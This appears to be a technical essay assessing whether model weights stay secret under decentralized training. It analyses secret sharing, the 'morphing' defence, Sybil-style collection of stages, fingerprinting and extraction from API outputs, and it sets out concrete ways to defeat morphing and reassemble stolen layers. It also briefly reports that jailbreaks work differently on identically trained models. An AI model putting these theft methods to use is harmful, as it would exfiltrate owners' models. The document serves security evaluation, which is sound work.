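Repeating the training would not normally produce the same weights. Training starts from random weights and goes through the text in a random order, and both usually depend on a starting number called a seed. Rounding adds more differences. Computers keep only a fixed number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that a graphics processor may split one sum across thousands of lanes and combine them in a pattern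 specific to that hardware. The same program with the same seed can therefore give different weights on different machines.

These differences matter little to someone who only wants a model of the same quality. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models of 300 million weights with different starting weights and data orders, and their final losses had a standard deviation of about 0.008. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so at a perplexity of 20 that standard deviation is about 0.16. Long and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a possible tolerance for calling two models equivalent. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs, ten at each of five model sizes, and found training highly consistent apart from some outliers. An attacker with unlimited computing could discard an outlier and train again.

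Models of equal quality can still have different weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models with the same training differed in which jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) worked on them. Giving two models only the same starting weights or only the same data order did not make them detectably more alike. Someone studying the original model's particular weaknesses would therefore need its weights, or something very close to them.

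An attacker with unlimited computing may even be able to recover the exact weights. *CertiSum* (2026) describes a training method that gives bit-for-bit identical results on AMD and NVIDIA processors. With such a method, the code, data and seed together determine every weight. If the seed has 64 bits, an attacker who knows everything else has at most 64 bits of uncertainty about a 15 GB model. The attacker could train a model from each of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible seeds and keep those that gave the same answers as the original. If the original was trained over the internet, the attacker would also have to try every possible history of nodes joining, failing and averaging their weights, but the number of histories is still finite.

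Splitting the weights with Shamir's scheme would not keep a usable model secret from an attacker with unlimited computing. The scheme guarantees that people holding too few shares learn nothing from them, but this attacker hardly needs the shares.

The argument fails if the training data are private. An attacker could train on other text and might get a model just as good at general tasks, but could not recover a fact that appears only in data the attacker has never seen. If a model were trained on a hospital's confidential records, split into perfect secret shares and never used, the facts in those records could stay secret from everyone, but the model would be useful only if somebody queried it.

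### Learning the model from its answers

Multi-party computation can keep the weights hidden throughout a calculation, but the user has to receive the answer, and the answer depends on the weights. Suppose several parties hold secret shares of one neuron from the small network, which computes 2a − b. A user can learn both weights without seeing any shares. Submitting a = 1 and b = 0 returns 2, which is the first weight. Submitting a = 1 and b = 1 then returns 1, so the second weight is −1.

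A large network's exact weights are hard to recover from its answers, but many different sets of weights produce the same answers, and a thief needs only one of them. An attacker with unlimited computing can try every possible set and discard any that disagrees with the answers it has seen. *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (Aaronson, 2011) used the same kind of search to show a limit on protecting programs stored as quantum states, which physics prevents anyone from copying directly. Such an attacker could still try every possible state until it found one that ran the program.

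The attacker needs a large but finite number of answers. A model with 7.5 billion weights of 16 bits each has 120 billion bits, so there are 2 to the power of 120 billion possible sets of weights, or candidates. Suppose the model always gives the same answer to the same question, and the attacker asks questions at random. A candidate that would answer at least 1% of questions differently has at most a 99% chance of matching the model's answer to each question. After about 8.3 trillion questions, the attacker could expect to have eliminated every such candidate, and the remaining candidates would agree with the original more than 99% of the time. This calculation treats every set of weights as equally plausible. An attacker who knew roughly what training produces would need far fewer questions.

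This argument works even if the data are private, but it requires access to enough answers. An owner can limit how many questions each user asks, and unlimited computing does not supply the missing answers. The owner can also limit what each answer contains. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied services that reveal scores for only the K most likely next tokens. In its test model, which had 151,936 possible tokens, the top 20 held an average of 82.4% of the probability. A user who saw their exact probabilities would know the total left for the other tokens, on average 17.6%, but no amount of computing on that one answer would show how it was divided among them.

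That limit did not protect the model's skill. The researchers had trained a small open model to solve arithmetic word problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to transfer the improvement to a copy of the model without that training. Training the copy on the top scores transferred 12% of the improvement, and training it on the scores for all tokens transferred 56%. Training it on the model's written solutions transferred 96%, which implies an accuracy of about 43%. The copy already had the original's other abilities, so the experiment shows how easily an added skill can be copied from a model's answers, not how easily a whole model can.

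It is less clear whether a thief can efficiently copy a whole language model from its answers. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) considers a table with a row for every beginning of a text and a column for every pair of a continuation and a next token. Each entry is the score the model gives that token. If the table has low rank, every row is a weighted sum of a few basic rows, and an attacker who learns those can work out the others. The paper proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any model whose table is close enough to this form, if the attacker can see all the scores.

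The proof requires the error to be inversely proportional to a large power of the rank, a condition real models do not yet meet. In OLMo2-1b, an open language model, that power was roughly 0.1, so halving the error would take about 1,000 times the rank. However, a simplified version of the algorithm produced readable sentences on a children's-story model with 8 million weights.

### Running a layer means having it

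A node that runs its layers on unencrypted numbers must hold a working program for those layers, because it has to turn the activations it receives into the correct ones for the next stage. It can save that program and run it again after leaving the network, which takes no special computing power. Anyone who gathers matching programs for every stage has the whole model.

The network can disguise the program by changing the coordinates of the activations, for example by reordering them and rearranging the weights to match. The node would still hold the same function in another form. An attacker with unlimited computing who had collected differently disguised stages could try every way of fitting them together until the model worked.

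Cryptographers have studied a much stronger disguise called obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that people can run it but cannot work out how it does its job. Jain and colleagues considered it for protecting models and rejected it as extremely impractical. They cite an estimate for a program that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1. Obfuscating it would take 23.5 minutes and produce an 11.6 GB file that takes 77 seconds to run. Even perfect obfuscation would not stop a thief who only wanted to run the layer, because the thief could copy the obfuscated program and run that.

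This argument shows only that a node can learn its own layers, not how hard the others are to obtain. It also does not apply to nodes that calculate on secret shares, because no part of the model can be run from a single share. A network of such nodes has the overhead of multi-party computation, and its answers still reveal the model's function.

### A claim about cost

An attacker with unlimited computing can obtain an equivalent of any model that answers enough questions, so "unextractable" can only mean that extraction takes too much computing. Long's 2024 essay sets such a condition when it requires that extracting the complete weights take more computing than training them. Elsewhere the essay applies the same condition to "a usable version of the model", where it is harder to satisfy. If the code and data are public, an attacker can retrain a usable version with the same amount of computing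 as the original run, and so never needs more than that.

Long and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no condition with the excludability ratio, which is the attacker's computing divided by the computing used for the original training. The attacker's computing includes what it contributes while taking part in the network. Suppose training costs $10 million, and an attacker spends $50,000 running nodes until it has collected every stage. If the stages fit together, as they do under plain sharding, the ratio is 0.005. If the attacker must spend another $5.95 million on training to make them work together, the ratio is 0.6.

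A high ratio protects a model only if the model was expensive to train. Long and colleagues were considering enormous models when they judged that attackers probably couldn't afford ratios above 0.1. Training uses about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so Pluralis-8B took roughly 2.6 × 10²² operations. A data-centre processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 18,000 hours to do them. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, the whole run would cost $45,000, and a tenth of it would cost $4,500, which many individuals could afford. For a model that cost a thousand times as much, a tenth would be $4.5 million.

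### What a testable claim must state

No one can test a claim that extraction takes too many resources without knowing the attacker's budget, what the attacker can see, and what counts as success. Researchers who study model theft through public interfaces often state such conditions at the start, as *Caliber* (2026) does. The table compares *Caliber*'s conditions with those of Long and colleagues.

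| | *Caliber* | Long and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | An ordinary subscription, with any questions the attacker chooses | Far fewer nodes than the network needs, plus further training that counts towards the ratio |
| What the attacker sees | A score for each possible answer, but not the weights, training data or architecture | The code, the data, the weights of any stage it joins, and the activations and morphing matrices there |
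| Success | Outputs close to the original's on inputs relevant to the task | Performance within a set tolerance, such as 0.5 perplexity |

Whether an attempt to copy a model succeeds can depend on how success is defined. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, the copy trained on all the scores closed 99% of the gap between its predicted probabilities and the original's, but it gained only 56% of the arithmetic skill. Judged by its predictions, the theft succeeded, but the copy would not have satisfied a customer who needed arithmetic. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) makes a related distinction between copies that match a model on ordinary inputs and copies that also match it on inputs designed to cause errors. The second kind is harder to make, so a defence that prevents it may still allow the first, which is all a competitor selling answers would need.

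### A fraction of the training cost is not a cryptographic guarantee

Cryptographers usually support a computational guarantee with a reduction, a proof that any successful attack on the scheme would also solve some problem believed to be infeasible. In Krawczyk's proof for short shares, for example, an attacker who learned anything from too few shares could also break the encryption. The designer can then choose a key long enough to make an attack infeasible. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys every second would need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. Each extra bit doubles that time while adding very little work for the user.

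The excludability ratio has no comparable setting. If the ratio is 0.6, doubling the amount of training doubles the cost of theft, but it also doubles the owner's cost, so the ratio stays at 0.6. A model thief also never has to do more work than the owner did, because the thief can always retrain from public code and data, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. In cryptography, an attacker has to do vastly more work than the user.

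The ratio also falls over time as training becomes more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They modelled capability as

capability = k × log(training computing) + b,

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. One year of better algorithms was therefore worth as much as multiplying the computing by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

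At that rate, a theft that costs 60% as much as the original training today, roughly what Long and colleagues measured in their own attack, would cost 10% as much in a year and 1.7% in two. This assumes that new methods speed up the repair of stolen layers as much as they speed up ordinary training. Some may not, because a better architecture is of little use for repairing an old one. Even then, an attacker a year from now could ignore the stolen layers and train a new model for a sixth of the original cost.

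The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mainly because their estimates of k differed considerably across the three Llama families. They also assumed that progress is equally fast for small and large models, which they did not have enough data to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an earlier estimate of two- to sixfold a year. At twofold a year, the cost of theft would take about two years and seven months to fall from 60% to 10%.

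An owner might accept this decline if the model earns back its cost quickly. Honest competitors can use the better algorithms too, so an old model would lose much of its value even if nobody could steal it. But anyone who claims that a model is unextractable should state how long the protection will last. A cipher designer could more than offset a sixfold improvement in attacks by adding three bits to the key, but the owner of a model whose layers have already leaked has no similar remedy.

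### When a hard problem becomes easier

Computational guarantees can also fail suddenly. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and was designed to resist quantum computers. It transformed a highly regular lattice, a grid of points in many dimensions, and forging signatures was supposed to require recognising the original grid. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this weakness when an AI model discovered a symmetry in the grid that made recovering a key much faster. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million.

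The attack still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size would restore the lost security. But HAWK would then be too inefficient to compete, and its designers withdrew it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes one of them, Léo Ducas, as saying that the specific design had failed, not the underlying mathematics. Several earlier attacks had come close, and a human researcher reached similar results later the same week.

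HAWK was not in use, but in December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. A correct proof by reduction can still lose its value if someone finds a weakness in the underlying problem, because the proof shows only that the scheme is as hard to break as that problem.

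Shamir's guarantee does not depend on any computational problem being hard, so a discovery like the one that ended HAWK could not make the shares themselves reveal more. A network that sends shares over encrypted connections still relies on the encryption while they travel.

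## Does scrambling the layers turn them into secret shares?

Scrambling does not turn layer shards into secret shares, because a scrambled shard still contains most of the information in the original weights, while a secret share contains none. Scrambling can stop shards collected at different times from fitting together, a property that secret shares can also gain through refreshing. The scrambling discussed here is the morphing step of Unextractable Protocol Models, a scheme that Long and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

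### Collecting a model by rejoining

Under plain sharding, a participant can copy the weights of one stage, leave, rejoin under another name and hope to land in a different stage. Long and colleagues call this a piecewise Sybil attack, "Sybil" being the security term for one person who poses as many. They calculate its chances for a network that assigns nodes to places at random in every round. If the attacker controls a fraction p of the nodes and each of S stages has R replicas, the chance of having held every stage after T rounds is

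[1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S.

With seven stages of 16 replicas each, an attacker who controls one node in a thousand has a 94% chance of holding the whole model after 300 rounds. A real network would reassign nodes less often, which delays the theft but doesn't prevent it. Long points out in *A Third Path* that the thief could then compress the model or serve it more cheaply than the network does.

Checking identities would help, but it would require a central authority, which Long and colleagues want to avoid. Instead, they try to make stolen stages go out of date.

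### How morphing works

Let W be the last weight matrix in one stage and U the first in the next. A morphing step has four parts:

1. A node in the first stage draws a random matrix T and computes its inverse T⁻¹, the matrix that undoes it.
2. It sends both to the next stage.
3. The first stage replaces W with TW, and the second replaces U with UT⁻¹.
4. Both stages delete T and T⁻¹.

Together the two stages compute UT⁻¹TW, which equals UW, so the model's output stays the same. After a fixed interval, the nodes repeat the procedure, applying a new T to the already transformed weights.

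In the example below, the sending stage computes two activations, c and d, from the numbers a and b, and the receiving stage computes two outputs from c and d. The input is a = 1, b = 1. The first T rotates the activations by about 53 degrees (its rows are 0.6, −0.8 and 0.8, 0.6), and the second rotates them by 90 degrees.

| Time | Sending stage computes | Activations sent | Receiving stage computes | Output |
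|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a + 2b, and 3a + b | 3, 4 | 2c + d, and d | 10, 4 |
| 1 | −1.8a + 0.4b, and 2.6a + 2.2b | −1.4, 4.8 | 0.4c + 2.2d, and −0.8c + 0.6d | 10, 4 |
| 2 | −2.6a − 2.2b, and −1.8a + 0.4b | −4.8, −1.4 | −2.2c + 0.4d, and −0.6c − 0.8d | 10, 4 |

Pieces from the same row always give 10 and 4. A thief who copied the sending stage at time 1 and the receiving stage at time 2 would feed −1.4 and 4.8 into the wrong formulas and get 5 and −3.

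Real transformers need some extra matrices. A block can add its result to its input only if both have been rotated in the same way, so the input has to pass through a conversion matrix on its way around the block. This matrix starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and then absorbs the rotations from both sides. Blocks also rescale their inputs according to the inputs' overall size. If T can change that size, another matrix is needed to track the original scale.

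### Overheads and stability

Long and colleagues measured the overhead of morphing every 30 seconds while serving Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. Morphing added about 3% to the running time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to the memory used on the graphics processor. Each step took about 0.05 seconds, nearly all of it spent generating the random matrix. One 0.05-second step every 30 seconds would add only 0.17% to the running time, so the 3% probably includes generating a separate matrix for each of the model's 16 blocks.

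Every multiplication also adds a little rounding error, which could build up. After 10,000 morphing steps in 32-bit arithmetic, the perplexity of Llama 3.2 1B and of Qwen 2.5 0.5B had changed by less than 0.01. In the 16-bit formats that many models use, the errors eventually made the models unusable. The remedy was to keep a high-precision copy on disk, morph that copy, and load a rounded version into the processor each time. At one step every 30 seconds, 10,000 steps take about three and a half days. The estimated error grows in proportion to the number of steps, so after a year it would be about 100 times larger, which should still be tolerable.

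Morphing disturbed training very little when T was a rotation. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-2 on 1.9 billion tokens, morphing every half a million tokens. The largest finished with a loss of 3.17, compared with 3.16 without morphing. They used the Muon optimizer, which keeps an average of past gradients, because they could rotate that average along with the weights. They could not have rotated the squared gradients that AdamW keeps, because squaring removes the signs. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both have squares (9, 16), but the first T in the example turns them into (−1.4, 4.8) and (−5, 0), so the new squares can't be calculated from 9 and 16 alone.

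### Refreshing true secret shares

Cryptographers faced the same threat decades earlier, so Shamir recommended replacing the shares of a long-lived secret from time to time. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes how the servers holding the shares can do this without a dealer. If a secret has to last five years and the servers refresh its shares weekly, the attacker has only one week to reach the threshold.

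The method adds a random polynomial whose value at 0 is 0. In the earlier example of Shamir's scheme, the shares came from 5 + 3x + 2x² modulo 17, with a threshold of three. Adding 4x + x² gives 5 + 7x + 3x², which still has the secret 5 as its constant term.

| Holder | Old share | Update | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 13 |
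| 5 | 2 | 11 | 13 |

Three new shares recover the secret as before: 3 × 15 − 3 × 14 + 2 = 5. If a thief has the old shares of holders 1 and 2 and the new share of holder 3, the same formula gives 3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + 2 = 26, or 9 modulo 17. The 9 reveals nothing about the secret, because holder 3's update was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16.

The servers choose the update jointly. Each one draws its own polynomial that equals 0 at 0, sends every other server the polynomial's value at that server's point, and adds up what it receives. Herzberg and colleagues prove that an attacker who stays below the threshold in every period learns nothing about the secret if the servers follow the protocol and can exchange values in perfect secrecy. If they send the values encrypted, the guarantee becomes computational.

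*ELSA* (2018), a design for storing large datasets over long periods, refreshes shares so that new ones no longer combine with old ones. Morphing does the same for shards. But refreshing starts with shares that already reveal nothing and keeps them that way, while morphing starts with readable weights.

### What a random rotation hides

Long and colleagues mainly use orthogonal matrices for T. These are rotations, some combined with a reflection (both kinds are called rotations here), and they leave all lengths and angles unchanged. In two dimensions, choosing a rotation uniformly means making every angle equally likely. This is possible because angles wrap around at 360 degrees, much as the numbers in Shamir's scheme wrap around at 17. The equivalent in higher dimensions is the Haar distribution. Multiplying a matrix drawn from it by any fixed rotation gives a matrix with the same distribution.

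This makes morphing similar to the one-time pad, a perfectly secret cipher that adds a fresh random key to a message. Someone who sees TW cannot tell which rotation produced it, and TW would have been just as likely whatever direction W pointed in.

The similarity ends there, because a one-time pad can turn any message into any other of the same length, while a rotation can turn W only into matrices with the same lengths and angles. For a rotation, TᵀT is the identity (ᵀ means swapping rows and columns), so

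(TW)ᵀ(TW) = WᵀTᵀTW = WᵀW.

In the example, W had the columns 1, 3 and 2, 1. Their squared lengths are 10 and 5, and the products of their matching entries add up to 5. After the first rotation, the columns are −1.8, 2.6 and 0.4, 2.2, but all three values are the same. An attacker can therefore rule out every W that gives different values. TW reveals WᵀW and nothing more, but that can be a lot of information. Each column of W describes how one incoming number affects the stage's output, so an attacker can tell from WᵀW which incoming numbers have large effects and which have similar or opposite effects.

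Long and colleagues do not estimate how much stays visible, so the percentages below are a separate calculation. They are based on the number of independent values needed to specify a rotation, which is d(d − 1)/2 in d dimensions. In two dimensions, that is one angle.

| Weights | Independent numbers | Hidden by the rotation | Still visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 matrix | 4 | 1 | 75% |
| 2,048 × 2,048 matrix | 4,194,304 | 2,096,128 | 50.0% |
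| 2,048 × 8,192 matrix | 16,777,216 | 2,096,128 | 87.5% |
| One block of Llama 3.2 1B | About 60.8 million | 2,096,128 | 96.6% |

The two large matrices have the sizes found in Llama 3.2 1B. The figure for a whole block is higher because all its matrices can share one unknown rotation. The conversion matrix that carries activations around part of a block contains only accumulated rotations. The holder needs this matrix to run the stage, so it can also use it to align all the stage's weights to the same rotation. A stage with several blocks would still have only one unknown rotation, so an even larger fraction would be visible.

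These percentages count independent numbers, not bits, and do not measure how useful the numbers are, but they are enough to show that a morphed shard is not a secret share. More morphing would not change the percentages, because successive rotations combine into a single rotation, so T hides as much after one step as after 10,000.

### "No useful knowledge of W"

Long and colleagues acknowledge part of this. A rotation, they write, leaves one of a matrix's two sets of directions unchanged, along with its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. They write that the rotation scrambles the other set, "giving no useful knowledge of W". They also found that rotated weights had almost no entry-by-entry correlation with the originals. That defeats the simplest comparison between two matrices, but not comparisons designed to ignore rotations.

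Singular values can identify where a model came from. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces one type of matrix in each layer to a single number calculated from its largest singular values, averages these numbers over eight groups of layers, and compares the results between models. Nine pairs of related models had similarity scores of at least 0.97, and 14 unrelated pairs scored at most 0.23. In a larger test with 120 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 identified 90% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the unrelated ones.

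Someone with a single stage could calculate only part of such a fingerprint, but could compare each layer's full list of singular values with those of public models. Light fine-tuning would not spoil the comparison, because small changes to a matrix change its singular values only slightly. *SELF* (2025), another fingerprinting method, relies on this property. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) counters owners who disguise single matrices by rescaling them. It uses products of attention matrices in which the rescaling cancels out. The holder of a morphed stage also has the matrices needed to calculate those products.

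A public relative of the model could even reveal the missing rotation. Rotating all of a transformer's layers together leaves its output unchanged, and Zhang and Goldstein (2025) build on this fact in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*. To test whether two models are related, they calculate the rotation that best aligns the models' token tables and check whether the match could be due to chance. If not, they repeat the procedure on other matrices. The method classified every pair correctly on a standard benchmark, and they report very strong results even for models trained on trillions of additional tokens.

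The tests used complete models, not morphed shards, but the same calculation applies to a single rotated matrix and its original. If a network trained its model from a public starting point, a thief could probably rotate every stolen stage back to match the public version. The stages would then fit together even if they came from different dates. Morphing therefore protects a fine-tuned public model much less than a model trained from scratch.

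Morphing also doesn't stop a thief from using one stage as the start of a new model. The new layers around the stolen ones begin as random numbers, usually drawn from a bell curve, and vectors of such numbers are equally likely to point in any direction. The new layers therefore fit a rotated stage no better or worse than an unrotated one, so rotation should do little to reduce the savings seen in the earlier GPT-2 experiments.

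The phrase is accurate if "useful knowledge" means knowing W's original orientation. A thief needs that orientation only to connect the stage to stages from a different time.

### Why not use every invertible matrix?

A rotation preserves so much because it cannot stretch anything. Morphing only requires T to be invertible, and a general invertible matrix would hide more than a rotation does. An invertible square W could become any other invertible matrix of the same size. A 2,048 × 8,192 matrix would still be about 75% visible, because T can only mix its 2,048 rows, and the attacker can see which combinations of those rows are possible.

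Invertible matrices of real numbers can't be chosen uniformly at random, just as real numbers can't. Consider 1 × 1 matrices, which are just nonzero numbers. For the choice of T to favor no value of W, multiplying T by any fixed nonzero number would have to leave all the probabilities unchanged. The size of T would then be as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, between ½ and 1, or in any of infinitely many other such ranges. The probabilities of these ranges must add up to 1, but infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity, so no such distribution exists. Larger matrices have the same problem with their determinants, which measure how much they expand or shrink volumes. Rotations avoid it because their determinants are always 1 or −1.

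There are only 78,336 invertible 2 × 2 matrices modulo 17, so a dealer could choose one uniformly at random. But functions such as ReLU are hard to compute in modular arithmetic, which is also a problem for networks that calculate on secret shares.

Long and colleagues also tried matrices that, apart from an overall scale, stretch each direction slightly, by a factor between e^(−ε) and e^ε. This choice is not uniform over the invertible matrices, so it makes some explanations of a morphed matrix more likely than others. Stretching also harms training. With ε = 0.01, the largest GPT-2 model reached the normal loss of 3.16, but with ε = 0.1 it reached only 4.48. Even when ε is 0.01, rounding errors grow by about 2% per step in the worst case, which compounds to a factor of about 10⁸⁶ over 10,000 steps.

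### What the protection assumes

Anyone who takes part in a morphing step sees T and can use it to update an older piece by one step. In the example, a thief with the sending stage from time 1 could apply the quarter-turn to make it fit the receiving stage from time 2. Proactive secret sharing is also vulnerable during updates, and Herzberg and colleagues count a server compromised during an update as compromised in the periods before and after it. Long and colleagues make newcomers wait two steps, or one minute in their setup, before they join.

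They calculate that an attacker would need to see every stage of a transformer within three consecutive steps. For seven stages with 16 replicas each, their formula gives an attacker with 0.1% of the nodes about a 0.05% chance of succeeding in a year. With 1% of the nodes, the chance passes 50% within five hours, but with 32 stages instead of seven, it is about one in 20 million over a year. The joining delay, which the formula ignores, should reduce all these chances, but the protection still depends on having many stages and on the attacker holding a small share of the nodes.

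The calculation also credits each participant with knowing T for only one step. A node that stays in place sees a new T at every step, and an attacker with two nodes could use that to collect the stages in order:

1. The nodes occupy stages 1 and 2 at the same time, so the attacker's copies of those stages fit.
2. The node in stage 2 stays there and records every T, while the other node leaves and rejoins until it lands in stage 3.
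3. The attacker uses the recorded matrices to update the old copy of stage 1. Copies of stages 1, 2 and 3 now fit together.
4. The node in stage 3 stays, and the node in stage 2 leaves to look for stage 4.

If every placement were random, collecting seven stages this way would take about 49 placements on average. A two-step delay adds only a minute to each placement. The method is exact for a finished model, but during training the weights also change between copies, so the stages would fit together less precisely. A better defence is to make it difficult to move between stages. Long and colleagues suggest keeping nodes in their current stages and giving priority to the nodes that have waited longest. An attacker who also stays below the threshold in every period could not do the same to proactively refreshed shares. In the example, holder 1 learns its own update, 5, but holder 3's update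 could still be any number.

Deletion also has to be thorough. With 16 replicas per stage, 32 nodes receive every T, and the network has to trust the honest ones to erase it. They must also erase their old weights. In the example, the sending stage's first formula at time 2 is its second formula from time 1 with the signs reversed, and its second formula is the first from time 1. Anyone with both copies can see the quarter-turn without receiving T. If a morphed network saved regular checkpoints, as Pluralis-8B did, any two copies of a stage would reveal the rotation between them. *Pivot* (2026), a recent design for servers that share a master key, has honest servers erase their old shares and all temporary data after each refresh for a similar reason.

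The published procedure also relies on one node to choose T honestly. A dishonest node could choose the identity, which would leave old and new pieces compatible. *Pivot* avoids trusting a single participant by having every server contribute to the update. Similarly, the nodes on both sides of a morph could each draw a rotation and multiply the two together. The result would be uniformly random as long as one of them was honest and neither could see the other's choice first.

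Finally, morphing gives no protection against an attacker who holds every stage. Long and colleagues assume that attackers have far fewer nodes than the network needs. They say their security relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, notably that most participants are honest, but that would not be enough here. In a network with seven stages and 112 nodes, an attacker with 20 randomly placed nodes would have about a 70% chance of having at least one in every stage, even though 82% of the nodes would be honest.

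## How much do failed attacks prove?

A failed attack shows that one method did not work, or needed too many resources, under the conditions of the test. It sets no minimum on the resources a better method would need. Morphing rotates the weights at stage boundaries so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together, and the main evidence for it is a single attack that required a lot of resources. Researchers who protect models on customers' devices have relied on the same kind of evidence for years, and better attacks have repeatedly overturned their conclusions.

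### Retraining a model whose layers do not match

Long and colleagues imagined a thief who had collected every stage of a model, but at different times. They took Llama 3.2 1B, treated each of its 16 blocks as a separate stage, and rotated the weights so that no block fitted its neighbours. They then trained the mismatched model on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and compared how much computing this took with how much it took to train the same kind of model from random weights. They ran the test on Meta's published weights and on weights they had trained themselves.

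They measured success by perplexity, which depends on the probability a model gives to each token that actually comes next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/50, the product is 1/1,000, the same as if it had given each token 1/10. Its perplexity is therefore 10, meaning it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity would be 1 for a perfect predictor and about 128,000 for a model that considered all of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens equally likely.

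The mismatched models started with perplexities above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model from scratch. Reaching 17 took about 80%, or 16 billion tokens of text compared with 20 billion. Meta's original model has a perplexity of roughly 19, so matching it would presumably take an amount of computing between those two. With the less stable matrices that also stretch the weights slightly, reaching 17 took about as much computing as training from scratch.

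Starting perplexity was a poor measure of the stolen weights' usefulness. The mismatched model initially predicted text no better than a model with random weights, but training from it reduced the computing needed to reach a perplexity of 20 by up to 40%.

### A ceiling on the cost of theft

The experiment shows that someone with a complete set of mismatched layers from this model can repair it for 60% to 80% of the cost of training. The cheapest possible theft therefore costs at most that much, and may cost far less. Long and colleagues define the excludability ratio on the condition that the attack "is the best possible attack". They conclude that the ratio is at least 0.6, which depends on this condition, but they do not prove that the condition holds. An attack at one sixth of the cost would lower the ratio to 0.1, the level above which they consider theft very likely to be out of reach.

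There is some reason to think an attack could succeed with fewer resources than retraining. The thief in the experiment retrained a model of about 1.2 billion weights, but those weights were correct except for unknown rotations at 15 boundaries. Specifying a rotation in 2,048 dimensions takes about 2.1 million numbers, so the thief lacked only about 31 million numbers, or 2.5% of the number of weights. A method that looked only for the rotations might need much less text. It might also fail, because when every boundary is wrong at once, the model's output gives very little information about how to correct any one of them. The retraining experiments don't show whether such a method would work.

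The test also used more mismatches than a real network would probably have. Pluralis-8B had 32 blocks but only six stage boundaries, so if Pluralis had morphed it, a thief would still have had runs of four or six blocks that worked together. The missing rotations would have amounted to less than 1% of the number of weights. Long and colleagues report that the best learning rate (the size of each training step) was closer to the usual rate for fine-tuning a working model when there were few mismatches, and closer to the rate for training from scratch when there were many. However, they give costs only for models with many mismatches.

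In other ways the test made the theft easier, because the thief had every layer, all from the same finished model. Someone who collected stages during training would also have to deal with weights that changed between one collection and the next. It is therefore hard to say whether a real theft would take more or less effort than the test did.

Perplexity on a single collection of text is also a weak test of whether two models are equivalent. The comparison model that started from random weights was trained on the kind of text used in the test, and it reached a perplexity of 17 on FineWeb after 20 billion tokens. That was better than the score of Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta had trained on trillions of tokens of much more varied material, and it took a small fraction of what Meta spent. A repaired copy could likewise match the original's perplexity but lack abilities that customers would pay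 for, in which case a satisfactory copy would cost more than the experiment suggests.

The ratio could be higher or lower for larger models. It rose from 60% to 80% as the target became harder, as one would expect if the stolen weights were worth a fixed number of training tokens. In that case, they would save a smaller fraction of a longer training run, and long-trained models would be better protected. However, two targets on one size of model are too few to establish this pattern.

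Long and colleagues expect the ratio to fall close to zero if an attacker can match activations from different times. They rely on monitoring the nodes' activations to prevent this. They also acknowledge that their single-machine simulations did not cover a real decentralized network or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes.

### Disguised weights on customers' devices

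Companies that put their models on customers' devices face a similar problem, because the device has to run the model but its owner must not be able to copy it. Many processors contain a secure enclave, a protected area that even the device's owner cannot read. Enclaves are usually too slow to run a language model alone, so designers keep the steps that need little computation there and run the large matrix multiplications on the ordinary graphics processor, where the owner can see everything. The graphics processor receives disguised weights, and the enclave removes the effect of the disguise from each result.

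A full-sized random mask would not reduce the enclave's work, so designers have looked for ways to disguise the weights that take little computation to undo. Early schemes included additive masks, which add values to the weights. NNSplitter (2023) changes only about 0.002% of the weights and stores their true values in the enclave. Other schemes shuffle or rescale the columns of a weight matrix, where each column holds the weights that produce one output number. TransLinkGuard (2024) shuffles the columns, while TSQP (2025) rescales them after training the model to differ from related public models.

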